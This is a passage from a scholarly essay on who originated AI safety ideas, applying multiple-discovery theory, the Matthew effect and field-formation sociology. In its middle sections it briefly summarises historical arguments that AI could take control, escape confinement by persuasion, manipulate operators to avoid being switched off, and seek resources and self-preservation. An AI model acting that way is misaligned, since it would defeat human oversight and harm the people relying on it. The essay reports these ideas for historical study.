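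In both cases we have to drop the single average, so we can't read a probability for AI safety from the table above. To estimate one, we would need to know how many people were thinking about machine intelligence in, say, 1960, how much they told one another, and how attractive the problem was. The ideas may also have had a common cause. Turing, von Neumann, Wiener and Good all wrote their warnings or conjectures within about a dozen years of the first stored-program computers, which ran in 1948 and 1949. They may not have needed to read one another to start thinking about what such machines could become.

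The claim of inevitability is less well supported than the statistics. Shared references show that papers competed, but not that the researchers were unaware of one another's work. Li and colleagues give the structure of DNA as one example, saying that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed it independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory before he and Crick built their model, so the two pairs hardly worked in isolation.

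Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that the index can also misjudge simultaneous discoveries. If two papers make the same breakthrough, one cites the other, and later researchers cite both, the index treats the cited paper as older work that the citing paper failed to displace. In the extreme case, that one citation moves the citing paper's score from the maximum of 1 to the minimum of −1. Kim and colleagues built an alternative measure from the whole citation network and examined the ten landmark papers on which the two measures differed most. All ten were part of simultaneous breakthroughs, published either by rival teams or by one team in two papers. The index may therefore miss some of the cases that Li and colleagues wanted to count.

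Neither method would help much with early AI safety, so somebody has to compare the texts by hand. Li and colleagues left out books and conference papers, which excludes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Omohundro's 2008 paper and Vinge's 1993 essay.

### Three conditions for a multiple

Comparing texts by hand requires a standard. Without one, any two people who worried about machines would count as co-discoverers. A reasonable standard would require that the texts express the same idea, that their authors had no direct contact and no shared source, and that the idea is central to each text.

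The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Economists usually credit Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras with discovering marginal utility independently in the 1870s, but J. R. Hicks complained in 1934 that anyone who reads them closely comes to resent the grouping. Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who had a similar doubt about the conservation of energy. Kuhn thought the supposed co-discoverers had found various pieces that others soon put together into the theory. More people will count as discoverers of an idea if we describe it more broadly.

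The third condition comes from a 1983 article on multiple discoveries by the economist Don Patinkin. In *Anticipations of the General Theory?*, Patinkin had concluded that neither the Stockholm school nor the Polish economist Michał Kalecki anticipated John Maynard Keynes. They mostly worked on different problems from Keynes, and where they did address the same one, it was not part of their "central message". An author who makes a remark in passing may not have seen what it implies, and is unlikely to develop it.

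*Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* criticises Patinkin for neglecting the established sociology of knowledge. The condition also favours whoever wrote the long, focused treatment, who is often already famous. It is useful for deciding who understood an idea, but less so for deciding whether the idea would have occurred to someone else. It therefore seems best to record the three answers separately.

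The next table compares six pairs of texts on three ideas to test whether their authors reached the ideas independently. The judgements are inferences from the texts and what their authors acknowledged. No sociologist of science seems to have made this comparison.

| Texts | Same content? | Contact? | Central to both? | Likeliest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing 1951, Wiener 1960 | In part | Yes | Wiener only | Related warnings |
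| Von Neumann 1949, Good 1965 | In part | Unknown | Good only | Possible multiple |
| Good 1965, Vinge 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Borrowing |
| Good 1970, Omohundro 2008 | In part | Unknown | Omohundro only | Possible rediscovery |
| Yudkowsky 2001, Omohundro 2008 | In part | Yes | Omohundro only | Development within a circle |
| Omohundro 2008, Bostrom 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Borrowing |

### Loss of control

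In his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them at some stage "to take control". In the same sentence he referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which developed the argument of Butler's 1863 essay, so Turing did not arrive at the thought alone. *AI Risk & Opportunity* cuts the quotation just before the reference to Butler. Most of the talk is about whether machines can think and how they might learn, and Turing mentions the takeover at the very end.

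Wiener's 1960 article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" describes a different danger from Turing's. Wiener's machine does damage by carrying out the purpose people gave it, when that purpose is not quite the one they wanted and the machine acts too fast for them to interfere in time. It need not be cleverer than people in general, whereas Turing's machines take over because they are more able. Wiener compares his machine to magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what somebody asked for.

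The two men also knew each other. Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* (1948) that he had discussed its ideas with Turing in England the year before, though that does not show that either took his warning from the other. Butler had raised the general idea that people might lose control of machines before either of them. Wiener also stated the more specific idea that a machine may faithfully pursue the wrong purpose, which Turing did not.

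### The intelligence explosion

Good first described an "explosion" in 1959, six years before his better-known paper. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Von Neumann had argued in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949 that automata below a critical size can only produce automata simpler than themselves. Above that size the process can become "explosive", with each automaton making others more complex than itself.

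Von Neumann and Good are the best candidate for a true multiple among the six pairs. Von Neumann's 1949 lectures were not printed until 1966, after both of Good's papers, though part of the argument had appeared in 1951. But von Neumann was writing about self-reproduction and complexity, not intelligence, and he did not mention any danger to humans in the passage. By Patinkin's condition he did not anticipate Good, even though their arguments have a very similar structure. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, so he did not develop his thinking about intelligent machines in isolation.

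Vinge's case is simpler. He borrowed from Good honourably, naming him as the source and adding to his ideas. Vinge's 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and says that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences. Vinge pursued some of them. He argued, for instance, that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine confined, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually talk its way out.

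An author's wording can reveal borrowing that the author doesn't acknowledge. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that the survival of man "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". The term is Good's, and the phrase is very close to the first sentence of his 1965 paper. If we counted everyone who described an intelligence explosion before 2000 as a separate discoverer, we would wrongly include Lukasiewicz and Vinge, who both got the idea from Good. Yudkowsky was also indirectly influenced by Good, since he encountered the idea of a technological singularity in Vinge's writing.

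### Different goals, similar means

The third idea is that machines with very different goals would have reason to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. It is usually called "instrumental convergence", a name from Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will". In that paper, Bostrom restated and extended the argument of Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), which he cited. Omohundro had derived the same conclusion from the economic theory of rational choice.

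Yudkowsky's part is harder to judge. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) gives an example in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so. The example illustrates, seven years before Omohundro's paper, how a harmless goal can lead an AI to acquire resources dangerously. But it is one illustration in a long document about how to design a safe system, while Omohundro made the general claim and tried to prove it. Omohundro also thanked Yudkowsky, among many others, for discussing the ideas with him. The two texts look like successive contributions from people who talked to each other.

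Parts of Omohundro's idea are much older. Good argued in 1970 that switching off the power would not be a reliable safeguard, because the machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, and later replace them with robots. The program in Ryan's 1977 novel seeks resources and tries to preserve itself. Omohundro added the claim that nearly all goals lead to such behaviour, which neither Good nor Ryan had made. If he did not know their work, he would have partly rediscovered the idea about three or four decades later.

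Whitty gives an example of why such gaps occur. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations, most of which was already in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan. The most likely reason Jordan's result was neglected is that it had little use until mathematicians could combine it with another, much larger theorem. An argument about what very capable machines would do may likewise have had little use in 1970.

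### What the comparison can establish

None of the six pairs is a clear case of independent discovery, so they give little support to the claim that the ideas of AI safety were bound to appear several times. They also give little support to the great-man account, because hardly any of these ideas began with Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Muehlhauser concluded from his timeline that the ideas had changed gradually as they passed between people, rather than springing from "a Few Great Men". The comparison of texts supports his account of the process and also shows that many of those people had read one another's work or met.

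Contact became closer in the 1990s. The Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in transforming humanity through technology, opened in 1991. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, members proposed many new ideas there that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Much of the early discussion was private by agreement, and Muehlhauser thought it nearly impossible to get everyone's permission to release it. For ideas from those years, a published text shows only who wrote something down for outsiders. Two members who published the same argument without citing each other could both have taken it from the same thread.

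The search for earlier statements is also biased. Muehlhauser started from the concepts that mattered to AI safety in 2012 and looked for their ancestors, but few people look for early versions of ideas that went nowhere. One reader complained that his timeline was cherry-picked because it left out everyone who had doubted the danger. Muehlhauser asked for examples of such criticism from before 1993. The number of people who considered the idea and dismissed it matters for independence as well as balance, because it would help show how ready others were to reach the idea.

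Even better archives would not let us test whether two people independently founded the same institute, as we can with the discovery of a theorem. Each organisation has its own staff, donors and reputation, and whoever starts a second one usually knows about the first. We can still ask whether someone else would have founded something similar, but to answer that we have to look at how many willing people and how much money were available, and at why nobody founded the field soon after Vinge's essay.

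Good's 1970 paper shows that someone can have the ideas, and even propose an institution to study them, without founding it. He wanted the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and the safeguards against them, to have been thoroughly discussed by 1980, and he wrote that "an association for considering it should be started". The Singularity Institute opened thirty years later, at first with a different purpose. Its founders' credit for the institution comes from having started it, since Good had already proposed one.

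## Testing whether fame attracted the credit

Most of the early ideas in AI safety had several contributors, so originality cannot fully explain why Yudkowsky and Bostrom get most of the credit. Fame might also be part of the reason. If readers give extra credit to people they have already heard of, two writers could get credit for a whole circle's work without anyone intending it.

### What the laureates said

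In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton relied mostly on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. They told her repeatedly that eminent scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for similar work. Merton trusted their account because they had gained from this pattern, whereas complaints from its victims might have been suspect. He named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which people who have much are given more and people who have little lose even that.

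Showing that credit is unfair requires comparing work of equal quality, which is rarely possible. Merton found two situations that come close. One is collaboration between people of unequal reputation. A laureate explained that if his name came first on a paper, readers took his coauthors for technicians, and if it came last, they credited him anyway. Zuckerman found that laureates often gave a colleague first place, and did so much more often after winning the prize, but Merton doubted that this corrected the imbalance. The other situation is multiple discovery. When one physicist was unknown, he was irritated to see famous physicists get credit for things he had also worked out. By the time of the interview, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

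Some people miss out on recognition because there are too few places. The French Academy has only 40 members, and Descartes, Molière and Proust were never among them. Merton said that such people occupy the "41st chair". In AI safety, a sentence about the field's origins in a research paper usually has room for only two or three names, so Hanson or Omohundro may be missing however fairly the author chooses. But the shortage of places doesn't explain why the same people are left out each time.

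Merton also thought that the effect could be useful. Scientists cannot read everything, so a familiar name helps them choose. One study found that a chemist reads only about half of 1 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. In a survey of more than 1,300 physicists, an average of 85 per cent knew a Nobel laureate's work, compared with 17 per cent for a physicist without awards. An idea may therefore spread faster if a famous person states it. Merton's example was Sigmund Freud, who focused psychologists' attention on many ideas that other people had also reached. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may have similarly drawn attention to arguments that had been circulating on mailing lists and blogs.

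Readers may start to judge the author's name instead of the work. Merton recounts how a committee of the British Association rejected a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh after his name had somehow become detached from it. When the committee learned who had written it, it found merit in the paper.

### How advantages accumulate

*The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton's sequel 20 years later, connected the effect to cumulative advantage. A scientist who does well early gets a better post, which brings equipment, able colleagues and news of current research. These make further success more likely, and the gap between that scientist and others widens until something checks it. Merton suggested some possible checks. For example, talented young people may not want to stay in the shadow of a famous teacher, and a poorer university can compete by concentrating its money on one department.

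The sequel also contains the best-known example of unequal credit for joint work. In 1966 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two papers back to back in the same journal. They planned the work, carried it out and wrote both papers together, and they alternated the order of their names. By 1985 the paper with Hubby's name first had about 310 citations, and the one with Lewontin's first had about 525. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to the Matthew effect, because Lewontin was already well known to population geneticists and Hubby was not. This is plausible, but the papers also differed in content. Hubby's described a method, and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it to natural populations, which may have interested more readers.

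Merton first admitted in a 1973 reprint of the 1968 paper that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been its co-author. Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, argued that so many women scientists had been ignored or denied credit that the bias appeared to be systematic. Zuckerman's case fits both this pattern and the Matthew effect, since she was a woman and much less famous than Merton.

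Authors can also lose credit when their ideas become so familiar that people stop citing the source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". He thought knowledgeable colleagues would still recognise the debt, but newcomers may not. In AI safety this probably hurts forerunners most. Someone who writes about an "intelligence explosion" today can assume readers know the term, and has little reason to mention Good.

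The evidence that credit itself accumulates is mixed. Merton cites a study of about 2,000 American scientists in which both publications and citations were more unequal among older scientists than among younger ones. A later study that followed groups of chemists and biochemists over time found that inequality grew in publications but not in citations, and Merton had no explanation for this.

### An urn with two colours

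A simple model called the Pólya urn shows how far cumulative advantage could go without any difference in merit. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, which stand for two equally able contenders. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Each draw represents a writer crediting one contender, and the more credit a contender already has, the more likely they are to get the next piece.

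The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. The probability of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the probability of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. All three outcomes are equally likely, and the same holds for any number of draws. A particular sequence with k red draws out of N has the probability

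k! (N − k)! / (N + 1)!

and there are N! / (k! (N − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(N + 1), which does not depend on k.

After many draws, the red share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. It is above 75 per cent in a quarter of histories and below 25 per cent in another quarter, so in half of them one of two identical contenders gets more than three-quarters of the credit. Whoever wins the first draw finishes ahead in three histories out of four. An observer who knew only the final result would naturally but wrongly attribute the lead to some quality of the winner.

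Chance has this much influence only if the urn is nearly empty at the start. If each contender begins with ten balls, one of them ends up with more than 75 per cent of the balls in only about 2 per cent of histories. AI safety in 2000 was close to the nearly empty case, with one small organisation and a mailing list, so a few early events could have had lasting consequences.

The urn model also provides a rough benchmark for the mentions counted earlier in two sources, the chapter by Burden et al. and the *Timeline of AI safety*. Suppose that everyone a source names starts with one mention, and each further mention goes to someone with a probability proportional to the mentions they already have. The chapter has 28 mentions of six people. Under the model, the top two would get 61 per cent of the mentions on average, and they would get at least the 79 per cent they actually have in about 5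 per cent of runs. Luck and reinforcement alone could therefore have produced the chapter's figures, though this would be unusual.

The timeline is different. It has 63 mentions of 40 people, and under the benchmark the probability that anyone would reach Yudkowsky's total of 12 is about 1 in 9,400. If his three AI box sessions count as one mention, the probability is about 1 in 1,300. Yudkowsky is therefore very unlikely to have been one of 40 equal contenders who got lucky. He wrote and organised more than most of the others, and the timeline reflects that. But the benchmark is crude, because a compiler does not add names one at a time according to how often each has already appeared.

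The urn model also doesn't show why people would reinforce an early lead. They might copy earlier histories, as website users copy one another's choices and donors follow earlier grants. Or they might take a well-known name as a sign of quality. Several studies have tried to isolate the second possibility.

### Measuring what a name is worth

Famous scientists may get more citations because their work is better. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) avoids this problem by looking at papers that scientists had published before they received a major honour, since an award cannot improve a paper already in print. It covers 424 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. It matches 3,636 of their earlier papers with papers by winners of other early-career prizes. The papers in each pair appeared in the same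 journal and year and had been cited at nearly the same rate until the appointment.

After the appointment, citations to the new investigators' papers rose only slightly relative to the matched papers. According to MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, the published version of the study put the overall increase at 12 per cent. The 2012 working paper also gives 12 per cent, but for papers written after the appointment, when investigators had larger research budgets as well as more prestige. Azoulay and colleagues believe such comparisons overstate the effect of status.

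The gain varied widely between papers. Papers published at least three years before the appointment had no noticeable gain. Those published the year before gained about 24 extra citations over the next decade, a period in which papers in the control group averaged 68 citations. Within this recent group, papers on newer topics gained about 2.3 extra citations a year and others about 0.8. Investigators who had few citations before the appointment gained about 2.9 a year per paper, while well-cited ones gained only about 0.3. A mark of status seems to matter most when readers have little else to judge by, either because the subject is new or because they do not know the author.

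A more direct test is to hide the name. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, found a case where this had happened by accident. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, announces each new proposal by email. From 2000 to 2003, clerks often replaced some of the authors' names with "et al.", especially in the rush before meetings. Simcoe and Waguespack compared proposals where this hid the name of someone who had chaired a working group, a role similar to a journal editor's, with proposals where it hid a less prominent name.

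Hiding a chair's name reduced a proposal's chance of publication more than hiding an ordinary author's name did. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), estimates that names account for as much as three-quarters of prominent authors' advantage in getting published, up from two-thirds in the 2009 draft. The effect is surprisingly large, because anyone could find the missing names by opening the proposal. The estimate depends heavily on just 127 proposals where a chair's name was hidden. The effect disappeared for proposals that a working group had already screened.

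These engineers were discussing standards, but their situation resembled early AI safety in some ways. They circulated proposals by email, anyone could contribute, and nobody had time to read everything. Simcoe and Waguespack found that proposals by chairs attracted more discussion on the mailing lists when the chair's name was visible. *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, a news report, describes an experiment that found a similar effect among journal reviewers. Hundreds of researchers reviewed the same economics manuscript. When the sole author listed was obscure, 10 per cent recommended acceptance, compared with 59 per cent when the manuscript carried a Nobel laureate's name.

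None of these studies examined multiple discoveries, the second of Merton's two situations. In 1968 he had suggested comparing the citations that scientists of unequal rank receive for the same discovery, and Hill and Stein (2025) made almost that comparison in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. The shared database of protein structures keeps new results hidden until about the time of publication, so Hill and Stein could identify 1,611 races in which separate teams had completed the same structure before either could see the other's result.

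The losing team's paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner's. This is much less than scientists fear. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, they expected to lose 59 per cent. Coming second evidently costs a team some credit, but nothing like all of it. How the two teams divided the citations depended on their reputations as well as on who was first:

| First to publish | Second to publish | First team's share of citations | Second team's share |
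|---|---|---|---|
| Lab of similar reputation | Lab of similar reputation | 55% | 45% |
| Better-known lab | Less-known lab | 65% | 35% |
| Less-known lab | Better-known lab | 46% | 54% |

A well-known lab that came second got more citations than the less-known lab that had beaten it. In the unequal races, the better-known lab averaged about 60 per cent of the citations, while the lab that published first averaged about 56 per cent. Reputation therefore mattered slightly more than priority. Hill and Stein also checked whether the better-known labs had done better work, and found almost no difference on two technical measures of quality.

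### Whether the extra credit is unfair

The laureates regarded the Matthew effect as unjust. In *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science* (2006), the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that it allocates credit fairly and tried to explain why scientists think otherwise. Merton's point about visibility can support such a defence. A discovery is of little use until other people notice and trust it. If a famous author's name makes that happen sooner, the author has contributed something that an unknown co-discoverer could not.

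Simcoe and Waguespack provide some support for this view. If prominent engineers had been getting weak proposals accepted because of who they were, their published proposals should have received fewer citations than other people's. Patents and academic articles, whose authors had less reason to flatter them, did not cite their proposals less. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that a well-known name was a useful sign of quality.

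But this defence justifies credit for spreading an idea better than credit for having it, and the word "founder" does not distinguish between the two. A reader could fairly credit Bostrom with bringing the risks of superintelligence to a wide public and still be wrong to think he was the first to describe them.

### Fame before and after the founding

AI safety's organisers were not famous when they began, so fame cannot explain how they got started. When the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky was 20 years old and had no degree. Bostrom finished his doctorate the same year. Turing, von Neumann and Wiener were far more eminent, and all three had written about machines that might escape control or improve themselves. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had warned about self-replicating robots in a widely read magazine article that April. If people gave founding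 credit to whoever was most famous at the time, Wiener or Joy would have a better claim than Yudkowsky.

But people usually don't decide who founded a field until long after it began, and by then the founders' reputations have changed. *The Matthew Effect in Science* describes a mild version of this, in which readers may at first overlook the junior author of a joint paper, then give that person more credit for it after seeing their later work. Something similar could explain why Burden et al. name only Yudkowsky as founder of the institute he set up with Brian and Sabine Atkins. All three were obscure in 2000, and only Yudkowsky later became well known.

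The study by Azoulay and colleagues suggests that new status does little for old work, since papers published three or more years before an appointment hardly benefited. However, the biologists who might have cited those papers had already had years to form an opinion of them. Someone writing a history in 2023 has probably never read the Singularity Institute's early documents, so a familiar name may influence them more. One could test this by checking which founders are named in descriptions of the institute written in its first five years and which are named in later ones. If early descriptions usually name all three founders and later ones name only Yudkowsky, fame would be a likely reason.

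Roytburg and Miller credited Yudkowsky with the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and left out Soares, as the laureates would have predicted. This is only one case, though, and they may just have shortened the reference, since Yudkowsky's name comes first on the cover.

### Bostrom at Oxford

In 2005, Bostrom became the director of an institute at one of the world's best-known universities. There is good reason to expect that this brought him extra credit. Merton reports the sociologist Stephen Cole's finding that new work by little-known physicists in top departments spread faster than comparable work from less prestigious departments. Bostrom was still fairly unknown, and few people had the expertise to judge his subject. Status made the most difference to the Howard Hughes biologists under these same conditions.

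A proper test would follow their design by matching each of Bostrom's papers from before 2005 with a similar paper from the same journal, then checking whether his gained more citations than their matches after the appointment. Nobody seems to have done this, and the result would be hard to interpret. He already had a research fellowship at Oxford, so his status did not change all at once. The new post also came with money and colleagues, which could have improved his later work as well as its reception.

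The available comparisons suggest that an Oxford affiliation was neither necessary nor sufficient for credit as a founder. Yudkowsky had no university post and gets about as much credit as Bostrom. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence but is not among the eleven founders on Ngo's list. The affiliation may have mattered more to academic readers, since Bostrom has more mentions than Yudkowsky in the chapter by Burden et al. and fewer in the timeline. But Bostrom had also written a long, systematic book, which is the kind of source an academic chapter would use anyway.

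Omohundro published the argument for instrumental convergence before Bostrom did, yet Bostrom has 81 per cent of the chapter's mentions of the two men. In the races that Hill and Stein studied, a better reputation was worth about 60 per cent. If fame has an effect of similar size in AI safety, it explains only part of Bostrom's lead over Omohundro. The rest would have to come from repeated copying or from Bostrom's other work, such as *Superintelligence*.

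### Hinton and Bengio

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio make a better test case, because they were already eminent when they took up the subject publicly. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In the spring of 2023 both began to warn prominently that people might lose control of advanced AI, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety. If fame were enough to attract credit for founding the field, recent accounts of its origins should include them.

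So far the two men seem to have received mostly attention, not credit for founding the field. None of the four papers from 2025 and 2026 compared earlier traces the field's origins to either of them. Journalists often call Hinton a "godfather of AI", but the title refers to neural networks, not safety. Four papers are a small sample, and they were written by specialists who probably know the chronology.

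The dates probably protected the earlier claims to credit. In the protein races, two papers released within a month of each other received about the same number of citations, but a paper released eight months after its rival received about half as many. Hill and Stein suggest that a longer gap makes it easier to see who deserves the credit. Hinton and Bengio's warnings came nine years after *Superintelligence* and 23 years after the Singularity Institute opened. Even a Nobel laureate would find it hard to take credit from people whose earlier work anyone can check, and neither man needed to claim it.

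They have a stronger claim to having made the subject respectable among established scientists, which is one of the four senses of "founder". The date is less clear for this sense because recognition came gradually, and their eminence was part of the contribution. A history of how AI safety gained scientific acceptance could reasonably give them a large place, although the Puerto Rico conference and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already won the field much of that acceptance by 2023.

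The result could be different outside the field. Merton ends his 1988 paper with the economist Paul Samuelson's remark that scholars work for one another's applause, not the public's. Many people first heard about the dangers of AI from Hinton in 2023 and have no reason to know what happened in 2000. If a survey asked them who first raised the alarm, quite a few might name him. Comparing their answers with researchers' answers would show whether fame attracts founding credit mainly from people who do not know the dates.

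## Weighing individual founders against the groups around them

Even if fame brought Yudkowsky and Bostrom some undeserved credit, they may have done things that nobody else was about to do. Historians and sociologists have argued since the nineteenth century about how much difference one person can make, and their arguments suggest what evidence to look for.

### Great men and their times

The essayist Thomas Carlyle gave the great-man account its best-known form in his lectures of 1840, where he said that "the history of the world is but the biography of great men". Much of what followed was hero worship, but Carlyle also answered the obvious objection that the times produce the person they need. He replied that in many ages people had called for a great man and not found one. He compared ordinary times to dry fuel and the great man to the lightning that sets it alight.

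On this version, someone counts as a hero if the right conditions can last for years without result until that person acts, even if they build on earlier ideas. AI safety is a fair example, since in 1970 Good called for an association to study ultraintelligent machines and nobody started one for thirty years.

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber took the opposite view in "The Superorganic" (1917). His favourite example was Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity attracted little notice in the 1860s. In 1900 three botanists reported the same laws within months of one another. Kroeber concluded that the state of biology had determined when the laws were rediscovered, and that no particular botanist was necessary. He later argued from statistics that most people with great talent have lived at times that gave them no chance to use it. Great artists and thinkers cluster in a few places and periods,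 such as classical Athens, but inborn talent in a population cannot rise and fall that fast.

The psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote the standard history of his discipline, thought in 1929 that individuals had mattered a great deal in psychology. By 1950 he put more weight on the *Zeitgeist*, the climate of opinion that makes some ideas easy to think of and others nearly impossible. He did not deny that some scientists are abler than others, but their insights have causes too, including what they read and whom they worked with. He thought people single out great men partly because nobody can keep all the causes in mind.

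Merton offered a compromise. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with some 30 other scientists. Each discovery would have happened without Kelvin, but replacing him would have taken all those people. On this view, a genius does the work of many other scientists, and losing a genius matters most when those others are scarce.

### Removing one person

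One way to make the dispute more precise is to imagine removing a person at a certain date, with everything before it unchanged, and ask what would have followed. The answer can differ for each of the person's contributions: some would have been lost, some would have come later, and some would have happened anyway. If Charles Darwin had died early in 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace would still have published the theory of natural selection that year. But nobody would have written *On the Origin of Species*, and without its evidence biologists would probably have taken longer to accept the theory.

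In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used the deaths of scientists in mid-career to find out what happens to a field that loses a leading figure. From 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, they identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm found other papers with similar words and subject headings. Azoulay and his co-authors treated each such set as a subfield.

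This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star, and they compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. They estimated the effect of a death by taking the change in the first group and subtracting the change in the second over the same period. They left the star's own papers out of the counts.

After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers beforehand, so the net gain should be roughly 0.89 × 8.6 − 0.11 × 20.7, or about 5 per cent. The direct estimate is 5.2 per cent, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

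The extra papers came mostly from people who had previously worked in other fields, and many were important. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent in their year, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central problems but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere. They did not publish more in total, so they must have given up other work to write these papers.

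The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star with above-average citations, compared with about 4 per cent for less-cited stars. Surviving allies may also have discouraged newcomers. The growth was smaller where more of the star's collaborators held influential positions, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

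Individuals clearly matter in these results, but they affect who does the research and in what direction more than how much gets done. The study covers only life sciences, where thousands of trained people could move into a gap. AI safety had no such pool of people in 2000, so removing a founder then might have left no field for outsiders to enter. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that gatekeeping may help a new field by letting people build on shared assumptions. To judge what would have happened without a founder, we also need to know how new fields form.

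### How a group becomes a field

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why experimental psychology became a discipline in Germany in the late nineteenth century. They argued that the ideas had long been available in several countries, but that a field grows only when people can make a career of it. German physiology had high standing but few vacant chairs, while philosophy had more chairs but less scientific prestige. A physiologist who moved to philosophy could get a professorship but stood to lose status. He could limit the loss by applying the methods of his old profession to the problems of his new one, which Ben-David and Collins called "role-hybridisation".

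Wilhelm Wundt, who had trained in medicine and physiology, took a chair of philosophy at Leipzig in 1875 and opened his psychological laboratory there in 1879. His students then had a recognisable occupation to enter. People elsewhere with similar ideas but no such followers came to be regarded as forerunners rather than founders. The historian Dorothy Ross disputed parts of this account, but the general idea does not depend on every detail of Wundt's career.

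Bostrom fits Ben-David and Collins's idea fairly well. He held an academic post and applied the methods of analytic philosophy and probability theory to questions that people had been discussing on transhumanist mailing lists. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fits it too, since the paper applied a prestigious discipline's methods to a subject with little standing. But machine learning had plenty of jobs in 2016, so a shortage of posts cannot have driven its researchers out. Yudkowsky does not fit, because he had no profession to bring with him. He had to create an occupation outside the universities, and Ben-David and Collins would have expected an amateur like him to remain a forerunner.

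In 1972 Nicholas Mullins, another sociologist, described how a loose group can become a specialty in four stages. His case study was the phage group, which studied viruses that infect bacteria and helped found molecular biology. The physicist Max Delbrück and the microbiologist Salvador Luria began working together in the early 1940s, and Alfred Hershey soon joined them. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded phage researchers to concentrate on the same seven viruses so that they could compare results. From 1945 a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York, taught newcomers the methods. The table compares Mullins's stages with the history of AI safety. The matches are inferences, and the dates are approximate.

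| Stage | What changes | Phage group | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose group | A few people share a problem but have few ties | Delbrück, Luria and Hershey, early 1940s | Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, 1990s to 2005 |
| Network | Members communicate regularly and recruit | Agreement on shared viruses, summer course | Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, from 2006 |
| Cluster | Members and students gather in a few places | Laboratories such as Delbrück's at Caltech, 1950s | Oxford and Berkeley, about 2010 to 2015 |
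| Specialty | Strangers can enter through ordinary jobs and training | Molecular biology, 1960s | Grants, courses and company teams, from 2015 |

Mullins's account gives individuals a role. He found that successful groups usually have an intellectual leader, who supplies the ideas, and an organisational leader, who arranges jobs, money and meetings. One person may fill both roles, as Delbrück largely did. The Singularity Institute tended to divide them, with Yudkowsky writing while others served as president or executive director. Readers who never dealt with the institute's office would naturally remember only Yudkowsky.

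Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compared new fields and schools of thought to social movements. They were interested in groups that pursue a research programme against resistance from their colleagues, and they proposed four conditions that favour such groups:

- High-status people are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their field.
- The movement can get resources such as jobs, money and prestige.
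- Its members have places where they can spend time with potential recruits.
- They present their ideas in a way that appeals to the concerns of people in the field.

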